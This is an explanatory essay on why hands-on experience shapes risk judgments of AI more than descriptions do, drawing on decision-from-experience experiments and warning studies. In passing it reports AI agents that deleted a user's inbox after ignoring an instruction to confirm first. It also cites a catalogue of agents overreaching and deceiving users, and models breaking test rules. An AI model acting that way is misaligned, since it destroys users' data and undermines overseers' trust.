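# Why hands-on use changes people's judgments of AI risk more than descriptions do

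## Two ways of learning about a risk

People learn about a technology's risks by reading or hearing about them, or by using the technology and seeing what happens. Psychologists call the first description and the second experience, and experiments since the early 2000s have found that people often make different choices depending on which way they learned the same odds. The difference matters for artificial intelligence because many serious failures are rare, so most users know of them only from reports.

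Two people can disagree about whether an AI agent is safe without either being wrong about the facts. An agent is a program that carries out tasks of several steps by itself, such as sorting a mailbox or booking travel. One person has used the agent every working day for a year without trouble and thinks it is safe. The other has never used it and is hesitant, having read that in one task out of 10,000 it does something seriously wrong, such as deleting files it was told to keep. Five tasks a day add up to about 1,250 in a year, and at that failure rate about 88 users out of 100 would get through the year without a serious failure.

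Both people may also know less than they think, because a user who reports "no trouble" may have missed some. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions of science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. For some of them, the assistant argued for the wrong answer every time. Participants who saw the right answer after each conversation followed this bad assistant 21% of the time, compared with 48% for those who never saw it. Those who never saw the right answer also trusted a reliable assistant no more than the bad one. Someone who uses an agent for a year without checking its work may therefore learn very little about its errors.

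A reader, by contrast, has someone else's numerical summary. Narayanan (2026) objects in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a single success figure hides whether an agent behaves the same way from run to run, whether it fails predictably and how bad its errors can get. Some rates are also published as lower bounds. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, does this when it reports how often AI models break the rules of its tests, because the automated monitor that looks for cheating may miss some.

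### Description, experience and hands-on use

*Experience and description* (Hertwig, Hogarth and Lejarraga, 2018) defines description as a full or partial summary of a situation that someone else gives the decision maker in symbols, such as words, numbers or images. Warning labels, accident statistics and news reports all qualify. Experience is the understanding a person gains by interacting with the environment.

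Whoever writes a description chooses what to include. A weather forecaster who gives the mean temperature has decided that the mean matters more than the variation, and whoever publishes an agent's failure rate has decided what counts as a failure and on which tasks to count. But descriptions can inform people about events they have never experienced, or that nobody has experienced yet, and spare them the harm of learning firsthand. Experience can't do this, but it carries immediate authority for the person who has it, and people learn from it with little effort, often without noticing. According to Hertwig and colleagues, its weakness is that people find it hard to learn from what could have happened but didn't.

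Hands-on use, which means giving an AI system tasks and seeing what comes back, is one kind of experience. Much of what people know about AI falls between that and a bare statistic. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) treats description and experience as the ends of a continuum, and three common cases show why a continuum is needed.

A demonstration comes closest to hands-on use. The audience watches a real event, but someone else has chosen the task and may have rehearsed it, so, as with a statistic, someone else has shaped what the audience sees. The audience is also passive, and Hertwig and colleagues note that people who direct their own learning tend to learn better than people who cannot control what comes next or when.

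A friend's story about an agent that wrecked a spreadsheet is strictly a description, because it is told in words. But it preserves more of the event than a percentage does, and it comes from someone the listener knows, which seems to matter. Pachur reanalysed studies of how people judge the frequency of different causes of death and, according to Technische Universität München, found that deaths in a person's own social circle were a more significant factor in these judgments than media coverage.

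A person whose welfare claim an algorithm rejects has experience of the system, with money at stake, but no hands-on use. She did not choose the system, cannot try it on another case, and may see only one decision from it in several years. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how many more wrongful rejections they would accept in exchange for faster decisions by AI. In the two studies that compared an AI program with public servants, claimants were less inclined towards the AI than non-claimants were, by nearly six points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated how willing claimants would be, even when the British study offered them money for a correct guess. Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if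 they knew a claimant or had once claimed some other benefit themselves.

That result gives some reason to doubt that people easily learn from one another's experience, or even that experience with one benefit easily carries over to another. It is weaker evidence about AI itself, because claimants differ from other people in ways besides their dealings with algorithms, and many may never have had an AI system judge their claim.

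### Four states of knowledge

A person facing a risk may have a description of it, experience of it, both or neither. Hertwig and Wulff illustrate these four cases with the decision to vaccinate a child against measles, mumps and rubella, and make a prediction for most of them. They acknowledge that the predictions are extrapolations, mainly from experiments in which people choose between money gambles.

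**Description only.** A first-time parent has only leaflets and websites to go on. A company lawyer is in the same position if she must approve or forbid an AI agent she has never used and has only reports about it. Hertwig and Wulff expect people in this position to choose as if a rare harm were likelier than its stated probability. The reports may not state any probabilities. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), a catalogue from a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. A list of cases doesn't show how often agents were used without incident, so the lawyer has to guess. Detail may raise her estimate further, since people judge a danger more probable when a warning lists its separate harms than when it names the danger in general terms.

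**Experience only.** Some doctors set the statistics aside and go by their own patients. If a vaccine causes a seizure in two children out of 10,000, such a doctor would have to give 3,466 injections to have an even chance of seeing one. The AI counterpart is a shopkeeper who has let a chatbot write her product texts for a year and has read nothing about its errors. She would be expected to underweight the rare failure, which means choosing as if it were less likely than it is. An important exception is the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on any lid again. A shopkeeper who loses a week of orders to the chatbot in her first month may give it up for good and so never find out how unusual her loss was.

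Summer Yue had learned about the risk in both ways. She works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, so she knew the written case for caution about as well as anyone. In February 2026 her agents, built with the OpenClaw software, deleted her inbox after ignoring an instruction to stop and ask for confirmation. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that she had first tried the workflow on a test inbox for weeks without mishap. Yue said those weeks had made her overconfident, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). One anecdote cannot show how often this happens, but it fits Hertwig and Wulff's expectation that experience often takes precedence when it conflicts with description. It also shows a separate hazard, which is that the setting where Yue learned to trust the agents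 did not match the one where she relied on them. In the real inbox, they lost her original instruction.

Sometimes people have neither a description of a risk nor experience of it. Researchers in Wuhan were in this position when the first reports of a new infectious disease came in, with no tabulated evidence and no history of cases to draw on. Officials would be in the same position if asked how an agent far more capable than any yet built would fail while running a power grid. Hertwig and Wulff concede that research on the description–experience gap is no help in such cases. People fall back on analogy, and their judgment then depends heavily on which analogy they pick.

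People move between these states. A patient who starts a long course of a drug having only read the leaflet ends up with more experience of it than the doctor who prescribed it. With AI, relying on description or experience alone is probably uncommon among adults who follow the news, because users almost inevitably hear about failures and non-users see demonstrations. The most important case for ordinary users is therefore the combination of description and experience.

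### What use might change

Using an agent for a year can change at least three beliefs, and treating them as one causes much confusion. *Perceived capability* is what a person believes the system can do. *Perceived personal risk* is how likely and serious she thinks harm to herself would be. *Perceived societal risk* is the same belief about harm to society.

People's judgments of an AI's capability, its risk to them and its risk to society need not move together. Suppose a woman watches an agent do a week of bookkeeping in an hour. She now thinks it is more capable and worries less that it will botch her own accounts, but she starts to worry about what will happen to bookkeepers. She might reasonably worry about fraud as well, since an agent that makes fewer mistakes is also more useful to someone falsifying accounts. If a survey asked her whether AI is risky, she could answer either way.

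Research on the mass media found a similar split well before chatbots existed. News reports change people's view of how serious a problem is for society more than their view of their own risk. If descriptions mainly affect judgments of societal risk and hands-on use mainly affects judgments of personal risk, then which has the larger effect depends on which judgment is measured. Personal risk may also be too broad a category. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026), a study of students on two courses, measured several kinds of perceived risk before and after the study, and they did not all change in the same way.

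### The claim in four premises

The claim that hands-on use changes judgments of AI risk more than descriptions do is plausible partly because it bundles several things together. Taken apart, it needs four premises:

1. Experience and description give rare events different weight.
2. Where people have both, experience tends to win.
3. Ordinary AI use supplies mostly uneventful or useful experience.
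4. People carry that experience over to AI risk in general.

The premise about rare events has the longest experimental record. Hertwig and Wulff estimate that, for events with a probability of 5% or less, choices from experience and choices from description differ by about 13 percentage points on average. That record is mostly about gambles, but the same comparison can readily be made with machines. In *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* (2016), Chen, Xiong and colleagues designed an experiment in which people learn the reliability of an automatic phishing warning either from a statement or from using it. The record is also about choices, and a gap in choices does not establish a gap in judgments, because a person may act as if an agent never failed and still give its failure rate correctly when asked.

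Hertwig and Wulff say only that experience often seems to outweigh description, and more so under some conditions than others. A warning has more influence at the start than after a run of safe experience, and a description loses influence when the task gets complicated. Descriptions can still matter to people who have experience. In the large randomized experiments of *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), laypeople's trust in a model depended on both the accuracy they had observed and the accuracy they had read about.

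Whether ordinary use is uneventful depends on the AI systems as much as on human psychology, and could change with the next generation of agents. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey in which users were much more likely than non-users to describe a positive past experience with generative AI. But only 6.5% of the participants were non-users, and the comparison is biased because people who have a bad experience with a tool tend to stop using it and are then no longer counted as users.

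Applying experience to AI risk in general is hardest for people, and the gambling experiments support it least. In those experiments, a participant samples an option and then chooses whether to take that same option. The shopkeeper has sampled product texts, so to reach a view about AI in weapons or banking she has to generalize across tasks, systems and kinds of harm, and she may decline to do so.

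The four premises don't determine whether use raises or lowers perceived risk. Perceived risk should fall if use goes smoothly and rise after a bad experience. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports both effects in one experiment. Among participants who learned how their predictions had turned out, trust in the AI generally grew over time, but it dropped after a round in which following the AI had made a participant's answer worse. Experience can also make people warier without making them more accurate. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), wrong AI suggestions misled 32.3% of participants with prior AI experience and 40.2% of those without. But when the AI was right and the participant was wrong, the experienced group changed their answers slightly less often (47.1% of the time, compared with 51.0%).

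## How experience leads people to underweight rare events

Most of the evidence that people weight rare events differently when they learn from experience rather than description comes from experiments in which people choose between two money gambles. One group reads the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The other group learns about the gambles by pressing two unlabelled buttons on a screen. Each press draws one outcome at random, with odds that only the experimenter knows.

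### Three laboratory designs

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) compares three ways researchers let people learn about the buttons.

The sampling design separates exploring from choosing. A participant presses either button as often as she likes, in any order, and sees a payoff each time, but she doesn't keep these payoffs. When she feels she knows enough, she chooses a button, and the experimenter pays her the result of one last draw from it.

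With partial feedback, the participant chooses repeatedly, often hundreds of times, and wins or loses points each time. She sees only the result of the button she pressed, so she must risk points on a button to learn about it, and while she avoids it she learns nothing more about it.

With full feedback, the participant also sees after each choice what the other button would have paid, so she can keep learning about an option she avoids.

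Everyday use of AI mostly resembles partial feedback. Someone who has an agent write a report sees the agent's version but not the one she would have written, and if she stops using the agent, she learns nothing more about it. Summer Yue's weeks with a test inbox were closer to sampling, since nothing she cared about was at stake.

### The founding experiments

Barron and Erev used partial feedback in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions* (2003). In one of their problems, one button always gave 3 points, while the other gave 4 points on 80% of presses and nothing on the rest. When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described the same two gambles to people in 1979, only 20% chose the risky one. People who had to learn by pressing the buttons chose the risky one 63% of the time.

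Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles, predicts that a small stated probability influences choices more than it should, so a 20% chance of getting nothing puts people off too much. But Barron and Erev's participants chose as if that chance mattered less than it should. Researchers inferred this from the choices, without asking participants how likely the event seemed.

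Unlike Kahneman and Tversky's participants, however, Barron and Erev's both learned from experience and chose many times instead of once. To separate these two differences, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa either the sampling design or a written description, with a single paid choice per problem, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004). The earlier result should have disappeared if repetition had caused it. The table shows the results for the six problems, each with 25 students per group. In every row, the first option has the slightly higher expected value (the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by its probability).

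| First option | Second option | Chose the first from description | Chose the first from experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for sure | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for sure | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for sure | 48% | 20% |
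| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and only the difference for the 20% chance of winning 4 could easily have been random variation. In every problem, people who had sampled chose as if they gave the rare event less weight than the other group did. They were less attracted by a rare big win and less deterred by a rare big loss.

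Underweighting rare events can also make people more cautious. When a gamble usually meant losing 4 and only rarely avoided the loss, people who had sampled its outcomes were twice as likely to take the safe option as people who had read a description. By the same logic, an AI tool that usually fails and occasionally does something brilliant should impress its users less than it impresses people who read about it.

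### One choice worked through

The choice between a sure loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32 comes closest to the case of an AI system that rarely fails but fails badly. Call the gamble option A and the sure loss option B. Their expected values are:

- Option A: 0.10 × (−32) + 0.90 × 0 = −3.2
- Option B: 1.00 × (−3) = −3.0

B is slightly better on average. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose B. Of those who sampled, 72% chose A.

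Students typically drew about seven times from each option. The chance of seeing no loss in seven draws from A is 0.9^7, or 48%. Another 37% of people would see exactly one loss, and 15% would see two or more. Nobody who draws seven times can observe the true rate of 10%, because one loss in seven is 14%. A therefore seems to carry no risk of loss to about half the people and looks worse than it is to the rest, since even a single loss in seven draws averages 4.6 points per draw.

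Hertwig and colleagues report that all 12 students who saw the loss less often than its probability implied chose A. So did 6 of the 13 who saw it at least that often, even though A had lost more per draw than B in their own samples. If everyone had picked the option with the better average in their own sample, about 48% would have chosen A, but 72% did. Thirteen people are too few to prove anything, but the result suggests that missing the rare event may not be the only reason people underweight it.

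### How large the gap is

The evidence now goes well beyond one experiment with 100 students. Wulff and colleagues pooled 80 data sets from the sampling design, with about 45,000 choices from experience and 31,000 from description. When people chose between a risky option and a safe one, choices from experience and description differed by about 20 percentage points. When both options were risky, the gap was about 7.5 points, and it almost vanished when the choices were scored a second way. Hertwig and Wulff, summarising the same meta-analysis, give slightly lower figures of 18.7 and 7 points. For partial feedback, they report gaps of 22.7 points when one option was safe and 7.9 when both were risky.

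The contrast matters for AI because the alternative to using it is seldom safe. A woman who does her own bookkeeping instead of giving it to an agent also makes mistakes. Wulff and colleagues suggest that when both options contain rare events, the effects on each may cancel out. The gap in many decisions about AI may therefore be closer to the smaller figure. The larger figure is a better guide when the alternative is dependable, as it is for an engineer who could leave a working system alone.

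Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap, but it shrank somewhat as participants worked through more problems. When one of the options was safe, the gap was larger for rarer events.

### Small samples, recency and remembered episodes

Small samples show rare events at the right rate on average, but more people see too few of them than too many. Hertwig and colleagues imagine 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a gamble in which an event has a 10% chance of occurring, so the expected count is two. The event occurs exactly twice for 285 of them, more often for 323, and once or never for 392. The average is still two because some people see the event four or five times, while nobody can see it fewer than zero times. If the event is an AI failure, users who have seen too few failures will outnumber those who have seen too many.

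People also choose to stop sampling early. Wulff and colleagues found that in 36% of the trials in which participants could sample freely, they stopped before they had seen every possible outcome. One reason may be that a small sample makes the choice look easy. In the samples people drew, the average payoffs of the two options typically differed by about 40%. People who read descriptions of the options could work out the true difference, which was typically 19%.

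A second suggested cause is recency, the tendency to give the latest outcomes more weight than earlier ones. A rare event is usually not among the latest outcomes, so recency would reduce its influence even on someone who had experienced it. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into an earlier and a later half, then used the average payoffs in each half to predict the student's final choice. Predictions were correct for 59% of choices using the earlier half and 75% using the later half.

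Later work has weakened the case for recency. Wulff and colleagues counted 21 tests of it, of which 10 found the effect, 9 found none and 2 found the opposite. In their own analysis, it appeared only when participants decided when to stop sampling. Fading memory can't easily explain this, because the samples that experimenters imposed were generally longer and should have strained memory more. Perhaps people stop when what they see decides their choice, which would make their last few draws agree with it. But stopping this way cannot by itself produce underweighting.

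The third explanation concerns people who have met the rare event many times and still choose as if it hardly mattered. *Probabilistic Representation Differences between Decisions from Description and Decisions from Experience* (Nie, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes accounts in which people recall some past episodes with each option and pick the option that did better in those. Even a person with long experience would then be choosing on a small sample of it. Suppose that 10% of her experiences with an option were losses and that she recalls five of them at random. There is a 59% chance that none of the five is a loss.

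Something like this must have happened in Barron and Erev's experiment. Across 400 rounds, participants chose the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 60% of the time, according to Blavatskyy (2003), *Note on "Small Feedback-based Decisions and Their Limited Correspondence to Description-based Decisions"*. The average participant would have played it about 240 times and lost about 24 times, and so almost certainly knew that the loss was possible.

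Blavatskyy proposes a rule even simpler than recalling episodes, which is to choose the option more likely to do better on a given occasion. The gamble beats a sure loss of 3 nine times out of ten, so the rule favors it. The rule matched the majority choice in all eight problems Blavatskyy examined, including one where it predicted a tie and participants split 49% to 51%. It ignores the size of losses, so someone who followed it would keep using an agent that was usually quicker than she was, however much damage its rare failures did.

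### The sampling-error objection

If people choose as though a rare event did not exist because they never saw it, the cause may be more statistical than psychological. Fox and Hadar (2006) raise this objection in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*. They distinguish sampling error, in which the sample differs from the true odds, from two psychological errors: misjudging what was in the sample, and judging it correctly but then giving the rare event too little weight in choosing.

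One example is the choice between a 2.5% chance of winning 32 and a 25% chance of winning 3. If 100 people draw eight times from each option, about 73 of them will see only zeros from the first and at least one 3 from the second. To them, the first option appears to offer nothing, so they sensibly choose the second. An experimenter who knows the true odds will record that choice as underweighting the rare event.

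Fox and Hadar obtained the raw data from the Haifa experiment and applied prospect theory to the frequencies each student had seen. Most choices fitted the theory, at about the same rate as choices from description. They then repeated the experiment with 46 students, who also estimated the probabilities. The estimates followed the observed frequencies closely, with a typical correlation of 0.97. Prospect theory predicted 40% of the choices correctly when it used the true probabilities and 63% when it used the students' own estimates. This suggests that people treat the odds they experience much as they treat stated odds, but that the odds they experience often differ from the true ones.

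The objection is largely right about the main cause, as Wulff and colleagues also conclude that small samples contribute most to the gap. But they found that the gap persisted when researchers reduced or eliminated sampling error, for instance by making people draw 100 times or by arranging the draws so that the observed frequencies matched the true ones. Across such studies the gap averaged 14.8 points, with individual results ranging from 3.5 to 26.1. Wulff and colleagues also looked at people whose samples happened to come close to the true probabilities. In five of the six problems with enough data, these people still chose differently from people who had read the odds.

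Matching what the two groups know is difficult. Some researchers write descriptions of exactly what another participant sampled. If that participant never saw the 32, the description offers a choice between nothing for sure and 3 for sure. Everyone takes the 3, so the gap shrinks simply because the choice is obvious.

Averaging over people can also create an apparent gap, as Aydogan and Gao (2020) explain in *Experience and rationality under risk*. Suppose everyone overweights small chances, treating a 10% chance as 19% and a 20% chance as 26%. Suppose also that people draw five times from a gamble with a 10% event, and that half of them see the event once and half never see it. Those who see it once observe a 20% rate and act on 26%, while the others act on zero, so the average is 13%. People who read "10%" act on 19%, so the samplers seem to give the event less weight, even though both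 groups weigh chances in the same way. Aydogan and Gao avoid this problem by having each participant draw every outcome from a finite set without replacement, so that all of them see the exact odds.

The effect of experience on weighting is therefore less certain than its effect on choices. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013), a reply to Fox and Hadar, argues that underweighting goes beyond sampling error. Aydogan and Gao point out that the relevant experiment shows only that people give experienced rare outcomes less weight than described ones, which could still be too much weight. In Wulff and colleagues' review of attempts to measure the weights directly, 12 analyses found underweighting, 14 found overweighting, and a handful were in between or inconclusive.

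The dispute matters less in practice for serious AI failures than one might expect. Most users have never experienced one, so sampling error alone would be enough to keep such failures out of their decisions. A later section calculates how long users could go without experiencing one.

Experience and description can also lead to different choices when no outcome is rare. In *Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* (Ludvig and Spetch, 2011), participants chose between coloured doors. One door always lost them 20 points, while another was equally likely to lose them 40 or nothing. They gambled less often when they had learned the odds by opening doors than when they had read a description of them. When the doors gave points instead of taking them, experience made participants gamble more often than description did. So when losses are frequent, experience seems to make people more cautious than description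 does. Ludvig and Spetch suggest that experience may change how people value the payoffs.

### Estimating a risk and acting on it

People can overestimate how often something happens and still choose as if it happened less often than it does. Barron and Yechiam found both in a 2009 experiment. Participants chose repeatedly between losing 3 points for sure and a 15% chance of losing 20, so the average loss was 3 points a round either way. They chose the gamble most of the time, even though they estimated the chance of the large loss at about 25%. At that rate, the gamble's average loss would have been 5 points a round, clearly worse than the sure loss.

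In *Simultaneous Underweighting and Overestimation of Rare Events* (2019), Szollosi, Liang and colleagues repeated this test in three experiments with full feedback. Participants played 120 rounds, and from the 41st round they also estimated the chance that the rare outcome would come up next. Whenever people both chose and estimated, they took the gamble more than half the time and overestimated the rare outcome's chance, which was 15%.

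This is probably because most participants thought they could spot a pattern. Someone who believes losses come in a predictable order can gamble when she thinks the next round is safe and decline when she thinks a loss is due. Since most rounds are safe, she will mostly gamble, even if she believes losses are fairly common. Szollosi and colleagues conclude that such people act consistently with their beliefs but wrongly believe that a random process is predictable. Participants who made no choices, and whose pay depended only on their estimates, came closer to 15%.

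Estimates can also be too high because people who are unsure of a number drift towards the middle of the scale, which is above the true value for a rare event. Zhang and Dai (2023), in *Self-truncated sampling produces more moderate covariation judgment and related decision*, found a similar drift when people judged whether two features, such as a person's age and taste in food, went together. People who looked at cases one by one made more moderate judgments than people who read a table of the same cases. Their decisions were also more moderate, so people's choices sometimes match their judgments.

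The form of the question also matters. Nie and colleagues showed 60 students either a description of a gamble with a small chance of winning or a set of draws that matched its odds exactly. Students who saw the draws were more accurate when giving a frequency than a percentage. An AI user might likewise remember that an agent made two bad mistakes in her last hundred tasks, but still answer inaccurately if asked on a survey for its error rate as a percentage.

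With AI, the equivalent of a choice is whether someone lets an agent send an email without checking it. A survey on how often people think agents fail measures estimates instead, and could find that users give higher figures than non-users even though they check less. But the participants who overestimated the rare loss had experienced it repeatedly, since 120 rounds at 15% contain about 18 losses. Their answers are weak evidence of how often someone would expect a failure she has never seen.

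### When one bad outcome ends the learning

Experience can also leave people too cautious, as in the hot-stove effect. Hertwig and Wulff note that people are more likely to choose an option again after a good result and less likely to after a bad one. With partial feedback, people see only the results of the options they choose. A person whose first impression of an option is too good keeps choosing it, and later results correct her. If her first impression is too bad, she stops choosing the option and no longer sees the results that could correct her.

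Suppose that a player facing the gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32 quits for good after her first loss. She has a 61% chance of losing within her first nine plays. If she does, she will have seen a loss rate of at least 11%, and she won't play the long run of harmless rounds that would lower it. Players who haven't yet lost continue, and the gamble looks safe to them. The same odds therefore lead players who quit early to overestimate the danger, while those still playing underestimate it but continue to learn.

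Few people in the laboratory react as drastically as the cat did to the stove. Barron and Erev's participants kept returning to the gamble after losing on it many times. Szollosi and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who had just seen a rare outcome at first expected it *not* to recur, and only gradually came to expect it again. That is nearly the reverse of the cat's reaction. But laboratory losses are small. In the Haifa experiment, losing 32 points cost a student 64 cents. A shopkeeper who has lost a week of orders to a chatbot has more reason to stop using it.

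How long she stays away from the chatbot may depend on whether she still learns how it performs. If she works alone, she has only the lost week to judge it by. But if the shop next door uses the same chatbot and she hears each week how it did, then, much as in the full-feedback design, she can find out whether her loss was typical without risking another.

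## Why warnings lose force after safe experience

In most of the gambling experiments, people had either a description or experience, but AI users usually have both. The claim's second premise is that experience tends to outweigh description when the two conflict.

Patients' use of the stomach drug Cisapride seems to fit this pattern. In 1995, when about 5 million Americans were using it, the US Food and Drug Administration ordered its strongest label warning after 61 reported incidents, including 4 deaths. Use then fell by 17% among first-time patients but rose by 2% among repeat patients. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings’ impact*, cite these figures as only suggestive. Repeat patients had already found that they could tolerate the drug, and perhaps that it helped them, so they had a sensible reason to keep taking it. To isolate the effect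 of experience, researchers have to randomly assign people to get the warning early or late.

### The same warning, early or late

In an experiment by Barron and colleagues, each participant chose between two unmarked buttons 100 times. One button always paid 10 cents. The other usually paid 13 cents but had a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $15. Before their first press, the early group read a warning that stated the odds and size of this loss. The late group read the same warning after 50 presses and learned that it had been true from the start. The key comparison is between the groups' choices in the last 50 presses, when both had the warning and some experience.

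An ideal reasoner should reach the same conclusion whether the warning comes before or after 50 safe presses, because Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives the same answer either way. Those presses are also very weak evidence that the button is safe. If the warning is true, someone who presses the risky button 50 times still has a 95% chance of never losing.

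The table shows how often people chose the risky button in the last 50 presses.

| Experiment | Participants | Warned early | Warned late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw only the payoff of the button they pressed | 62 | 44% | about 63% |
| Saw the payoffs of both buttons | 67 | 53% | 80% |
| Saw both payoffs, with any $15 loss announced at the end | 46 | 46% | 71% |
| Watched 50 pairs of payoffs before choosing | 60 | 77% | no significant difference |

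The first result could be due to chance. It could also have arisen because people who were warned early pressed the risky button less and so saw fewer of its good payoffs. The second experiment rules out the second explanation, because everyone saw both payoffs. But in both experiments, Barron and colleagues excluded the few people who incurred the $15 loss, and the boldest players were the most likely to incur it. In the third experiment, they postponed the loss so that they didn't have to exclude anyone, and the gap remained.

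A late warning still had some effect. In the first experiment, the late group chose the risky button 84% of the time before the warning and about 63% afterwards.

Part of the gap was due to habit, as people tended to repeat their recent choices and the late group had spent 50 presses getting used to the risky button. Barron and colleagues estimate that habit accounted for almost 80% of the difference just after the late warning, but that the effect faded quickly. Over the whole second half, they attribute 70% to 90% of the difference to people giving more weight to a warning that came first.

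The fourth experiment suggests that giving a warning early helps only if people make their own first decision soon afterward. The early group read the warning, then watched outcomes for 50 rounds before choosing. The timing of the warning no longer made a detectable difference, and even the early group took the risk 77% of the time. With 60 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But if the result holds, a warning in a training course may have little effect on an employee who then watches a month of smooth demonstrations before getting her own agent.

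The late group's choice was not necessarily a bad one, since the risky button paid about 11.5 cents a press on average, against 10 for the safe one. To find out what people would choose with full information, Barron and colleagues described both buttons to 50 others and had them decide in advance how to use 100 presses. Of those who had to pick one button for all 100, 28% picked the risky one. Those who could divide their presses put 24% of them on the risky one. The early group was closer to these figures, which Barron and colleagues take as a sign that early warnings help people do what they really want. This is debatable because people who only read about a rare loss tend to give it too much weight. Someone who keeps using an agent after reading about a rare failure may have judged correctly that the time it saves is worth the risk.

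Some evidence also goes against the order effect. Harvey and his colleagues expected a warning label to have less effect on people who had more experience before seeing it, but the amount of earlier experience made no difference. Their labels could even increase risk taking. *Warning* (2026) suggests that warnings can do this by drawing attention to an option that people might otherwise have overlooked and that usually turns out to be rewarding. Its first experiment, on risky clicks, supported two predictions: that warnings backfire at first when people would hardly have considered the risky option without them, and that people choose that option more often as they gain experience, provided losses from it are rare. The evidence that safe experience increases risk taking is therefore broader than the evidence that early warnings work better than late ones.

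### When the odds stay on the screen

People who are warned late have already formed a habit without knowing the risk. A stricter test is to tell them everything at the start and keep the odds in view. Yechiam, Barron and Erev (2005), in *The role of personal experience in contributing to different patterns of response*, did this with 78 students in Haifa, who had to choose between two ways of losing small sums. The safe option usually cost 2 agorot (less than half a US cent), but once in 200 rounds on average it cost 8. The risky option usually cost 1 agora, but just as rarely it cost 200. The average losses were almost identical.

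Students who divided 100 rounds between the options in advance gave 42% of them to the risky one. Students who played round by round, with the same odds on the screen, chose it 69% of the time. On the first round they were no more inclined to take the risk than the others, so the difference emerged as they played. Only 4 of these 24 players suffered the large loss, and all four afterward chose the risky option more often than the safe one. The groups were small, and the difference between 42% and 69% is statistically significant by the usual standard only because Yechiam and colleagues had predicted its direction.

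In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues (2016) collected a much larger data set. They had 125 students make 25 choices in each of 30 problems, with a description of the payoffs always available. The students saw no results for the first five choices, but after each later choice they saw what both options had paid. The problems covered 14 known anomalies, which are patterns of choice that conflict with picking the highest average payoff. Ten came from research on description alone, and most of these ten disappeared or reversed after a few rounds of feedback.

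One of the ten is the certainty effect. Many people prefer a sure 3 to an 80% chance of 4. But when both chances are divided by four, to 25% and 20%, most prefer the chance of 4. Before feedback, 42% of choices went to the larger prize in the first problem and 61% in the second. With feedback, the figures were 60% and 62%, so the inconsistency disappeared. The larger prize has the higher average payoff in both problems, so experience also improved the students' choices here.

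Feedback was less helpful with rare events. When students chose between losing 1 for sure and a 5% chance of losing 20, the average loss was the same, but with feedback they took the gamble 63% of the time. The screen showed the 5% every time they chose. In another problem, they could take a sure 19 or a gamble that paid 20 nine times out of ten and otherwise lost 20. The gamble usually paid more, but its average was only 16, and the students still preferred the sure 19 after feedback. So safe experience does not make people disregard every loss they have read about. An agent that wrecked one task in ten would probably not keep its users for long, even if it did the other nine well.

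In *Effects of feedback and complexity on repeated decisions from description*, Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) draw the stronger conclusion that people neglect the description altogether once they have feedback. In their study, two learning models that used only observed outcomes could account for the choices of people who also had written odds.

But people may behave as if they had ignored a description because it told them nothing new. Weiss-Cohen, Konstantinidis and colleagues (2018), in *Task complexity moderates the influence of descriptions in decisions from experience*, point out that the description in such studies contains the same information as the feedback. Descriptions did change behavior when they added information, as in the experiments by Barron and colleagues. Weiss-Cohen and colleagues conclude that people discount descriptions but don't ignore them. Like the $15 warning,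 most warnings about serious AI failures add information, because they describe something the user has never seen.

### Residents and tourists

Yechiam and colleagues designed their laboratory study to explain why terrorist attacks in Israel deterred foreign tourists for longer than Israelis. Between September 2000 and October 2003, attacks killed people in Israel every month, many of them in cafés, restaurants and hotels. In October 2000, the number of nights spent in Israeli hotels fell by almost 60% among foreign tourists and by about 10% among Israelis. A year later, it had fallen by a further 80% among foreign tourists but risen by 20% among Israelis. Café revenues also rose in 2002 and 2003, although the attacks had not become less frequent.

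Foreigners knew about the danger mainly from news reports. On this account, Israelis returned to the hotels and cafés because they had the same reports but had also gone out many times without coming to harm. Another explanation is that tourists could easily pick another country, while residents could avoid cafés only by giving them up. Some Israelis also ate out to show solidarity, and hotels cut their prices. Price cuts cannot fully explain the return, since Israelis' hotel stays continued to increase after the best offers in January 2001.

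Yechiam and colleagues also surveyed 152 Haifa residents by telephone to see how each person's reactions had changed. Forty percent said they had planned to go to restaurants less. Of these, 42% had changed their minds, after about a month on average, and only one respondent had moved in the opposite direction. The survey relied on memory and cannot show why people changed their minds. They may have come to feel safe, or just grown tired of staying in.

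### When description keeps its influence

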